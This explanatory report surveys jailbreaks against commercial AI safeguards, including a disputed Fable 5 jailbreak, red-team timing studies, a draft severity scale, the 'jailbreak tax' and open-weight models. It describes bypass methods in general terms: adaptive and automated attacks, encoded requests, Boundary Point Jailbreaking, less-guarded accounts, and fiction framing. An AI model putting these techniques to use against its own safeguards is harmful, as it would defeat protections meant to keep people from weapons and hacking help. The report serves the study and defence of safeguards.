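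An attacker can also avoid the safeguards by gaining access to an account with fewer of them. OpenAI gives verified security workers a version of its service called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write code proving that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires Daybreak Blue users to have extra account security.

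### A jailbreak that took a model offline

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Separately, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

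On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. Less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code. If so, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can repeat the tests on the less capable models.

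The company explains the incident in terms of its "safety margin". It sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. A jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside this margin, such as finding a simple bug, and not the dangerous help the filters are meant to block.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure comes from a fixed test of that one technique, not modified versions of it. The new filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

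The disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was led Anthropic to propose a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total score sets a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below.

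The same jailbreak can become less serious as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored highly, but one that makes a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of the draft scale, so this would not rule out a jailbreak at the level below.

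An independent test of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found, as academic studies had, that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had three other models check every apparent success. The two models blocked nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise. Most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of requests.

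A wide safety margin hinders honest users, and Anthropic has already narrowed one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all of the newly allowed requests are harmless, biologists gain a great deal at little risk, but the narrower margin also leaves less room for error when someone finds a new jailbreak.

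### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. Because experts have always found one, UK AISI's measure of how long they take is more informative than whether they succeed.

The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

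If the first jailbreak took 10 minutes and an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the cost would have risen from $25 to $1,000. That would deter a bored teenager but probably not a determined group, although the group would also need to find someone with the skill.

The comparison covers two models and one kind of misuse, and UK AISI found increases only for certain models and kinds of request. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the level of protection varied substantially between developers. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can choose the least protected one that is capable enough.

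Government testers also help improve the filters they attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers and found vulnerabilities before and after release, which Anthropic used to strengthen the filters. Experts who test the repaired system have to find new attacks, so some of the increase in time may be because earlier testers had already found the easier ones. These repairs make the system more secure as long as other attackers would have tried the same easy attacks first.

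The hours reported by UK AISI and Anthropic are not directly comparable. UK AISI times experts, Anthropic's bounty includes anyone the company accepts, and the two programmes use different questions and standards of success. Finding the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours, but this does not show that the system is several times harder to break than the newer model in UK AISI's comparison.

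The most recent of these tests date from September 2026. The results may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released in November with new models behind the safeguards.

### Does a jailbroken model lose ability?

Some jailbreaks make the model worse at the task the attacker wants help with, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a request, follow elaborate instructions and disguise its answer may have less capacity left for the task itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

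Zhu and colleagues tested whether the tax makes up for gaps in the filters by leaving jailbroken models with advice too poor to be of much use. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and government red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a capable attacker would.

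Jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less in stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Most of the 28 jailbreaks use a code to hide the request, and the stronger models are better at reading these codes.

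The loss also depended on the task. Jailbroken models lost an average of 21.8% of their normal accuracy on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment in which the model had to carry out a longer task independently, the average loss was 40%. Planning a weapon is more like a long task than a quiz, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss for the most dangerous uses.

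For most of the jailbreaks, attackers had to choose between evading the filter and preserving the model's ability. Complex codes got past the filter 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided this tradeoff because it leaves the question unchanged, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5% on all three models that the filter protects. Versions of the attack that evaded the filter more effectively did not reduce accuracy any further.

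Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right as a general rule, since the tax shrinks as models improve and the best attack barely reduces a model's performance. A developer can still measure the tax for a particular jailbreak to judge how serious that jailbreak is, as OpenAI does.

### Models that anyone can download

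Outer safeguards protect only models that the developer runs. If the developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can run the model on their own computers without the filters, and the developer cannot ban accounts or fix weaknesses in those copies. The model's safety training remains, but users can weaken it by training the model further.

One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that doing this for openly available models that work with proteins removed the dangerous ability without much damage to their other abilities, but that the effect did not necessarily last when someone trained the models again. These models are specialised scientific tools, so the finding may not carry over to chatbots.

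Open models also limit what the filters on closed models can achieve, because a filter can only keep attackers from getting help that no unprotected model offers. Anthropic used this argument in the Fable 5 incident to show that a jailbreak was harmless, but it also means that a filter loses value whenever an open model catches up. How long a filter delays attackers depends on how far behind the open models are.

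### Always breakable, increasingly expensive

UK AISI's unbroken record of successful attacks supports a pessimistic view of safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. There is also evidence for optimism, because the expert time needed for an attack has risen 40-fold and 1,736 hours of work turned up only one high-risk vulnerability. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost about $174,000.

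Both views are right, but they differ on which attackers matter. Someone who would give up after an evening is probably no longer a threat to the best-protected products. A state or a well-funded group can pay for thousands of hours of work, and may need only one jailbreak. Rising costs should stop the attackers in between, who have some skill but little money.

The evidence that attacks take increasing effort is incomplete for these attackers because it mostly measures human labour, which Boundary Point Jailbreaking replaces with automated queries. Filters that take an expert weeks to defeat may take much less effort to defeat with a program, and an attacker who succeeds once can share or sell the result.

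How difficult an automated attack is depends largely on whether the company links the many queries and closes the accounts behind them. Published tests cover how often filters block an attack much more thoroughly than how quickly companies detect a campaign of attacks, though detection speed may matter more as attacks become automated.

Repairs also increase the effort an attack requires. Anthropic built and released a filter against the technique in Amazon's report in less than three weeks, though it took the model offline in the meantime. A jailbreak that takes a month to find and works for two weeks isn't worth the effort for most attackers, but it is still enough for someone who needs the answer to one dangerous question.

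### Which harms get the strongest filters

The strongest filters guard against the use of models for weapons and hacking. OpenAI's real-time misuse monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 cover high-risk areas "such as biology and cybersecurity".

The testing has the same emphasis. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Anthropic's bounties for Constitutional Classifiers covered weapons, and its newer programme for Fable 5 rewards or reviews cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI used its 200,000 GPU-hours to test its biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

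Self-harm and child safety have protections outside the model. The closest to the hacking safeguards are OpenAI's safety context for self-harm and its content limits and parental controls for teenagers. These measures mostly help the model respond better or restrict what a young user sees. OpenAI has not published a search for universal jailbreaks against them like the one it ran for hacking. Anthropic's card lists child safety and mental health among its tests of how the model responds, separately from the robustness tests of its cybersecurity safeguards.

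Some of this difference is reasonable. A single attack with a biological weapon could kill many people, so a company can justify spending more to prevent it. Blocking a question about making a toxin is also sensible, and if the filter blocks a harmless question by mistake, a student loses an answer. But a suicidal person who gets an error message may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect reply.

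False alarms are also a problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a self-harm filter caught all of these and wrongly flagged another 0.05% of messages, an excellent error rate, half of its flags would still be false alarms. Some would interrupt people who were grieving, writing a novel or asking how to help a friend.

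These are reasons for a self-harm safeguard to do something other than block, such as pass the conversation to a more careful model, but not reasons to test it against weaker attacks. A distressed user who presents a question about methods as research for a story is using a common kind of jailbreak, even if the user isn't trying to defeat a filter.

Models should block sexual content involving children without exception, because no honest user needs it. A filter for this content could work much like the filters for weapons, and bug bounty participants could test its rules using written descriptions of what it should refuse, without producing illegal material. Users did not need a jailbreak to get Grok to publish thousands of sexualised images that appeared to show children.
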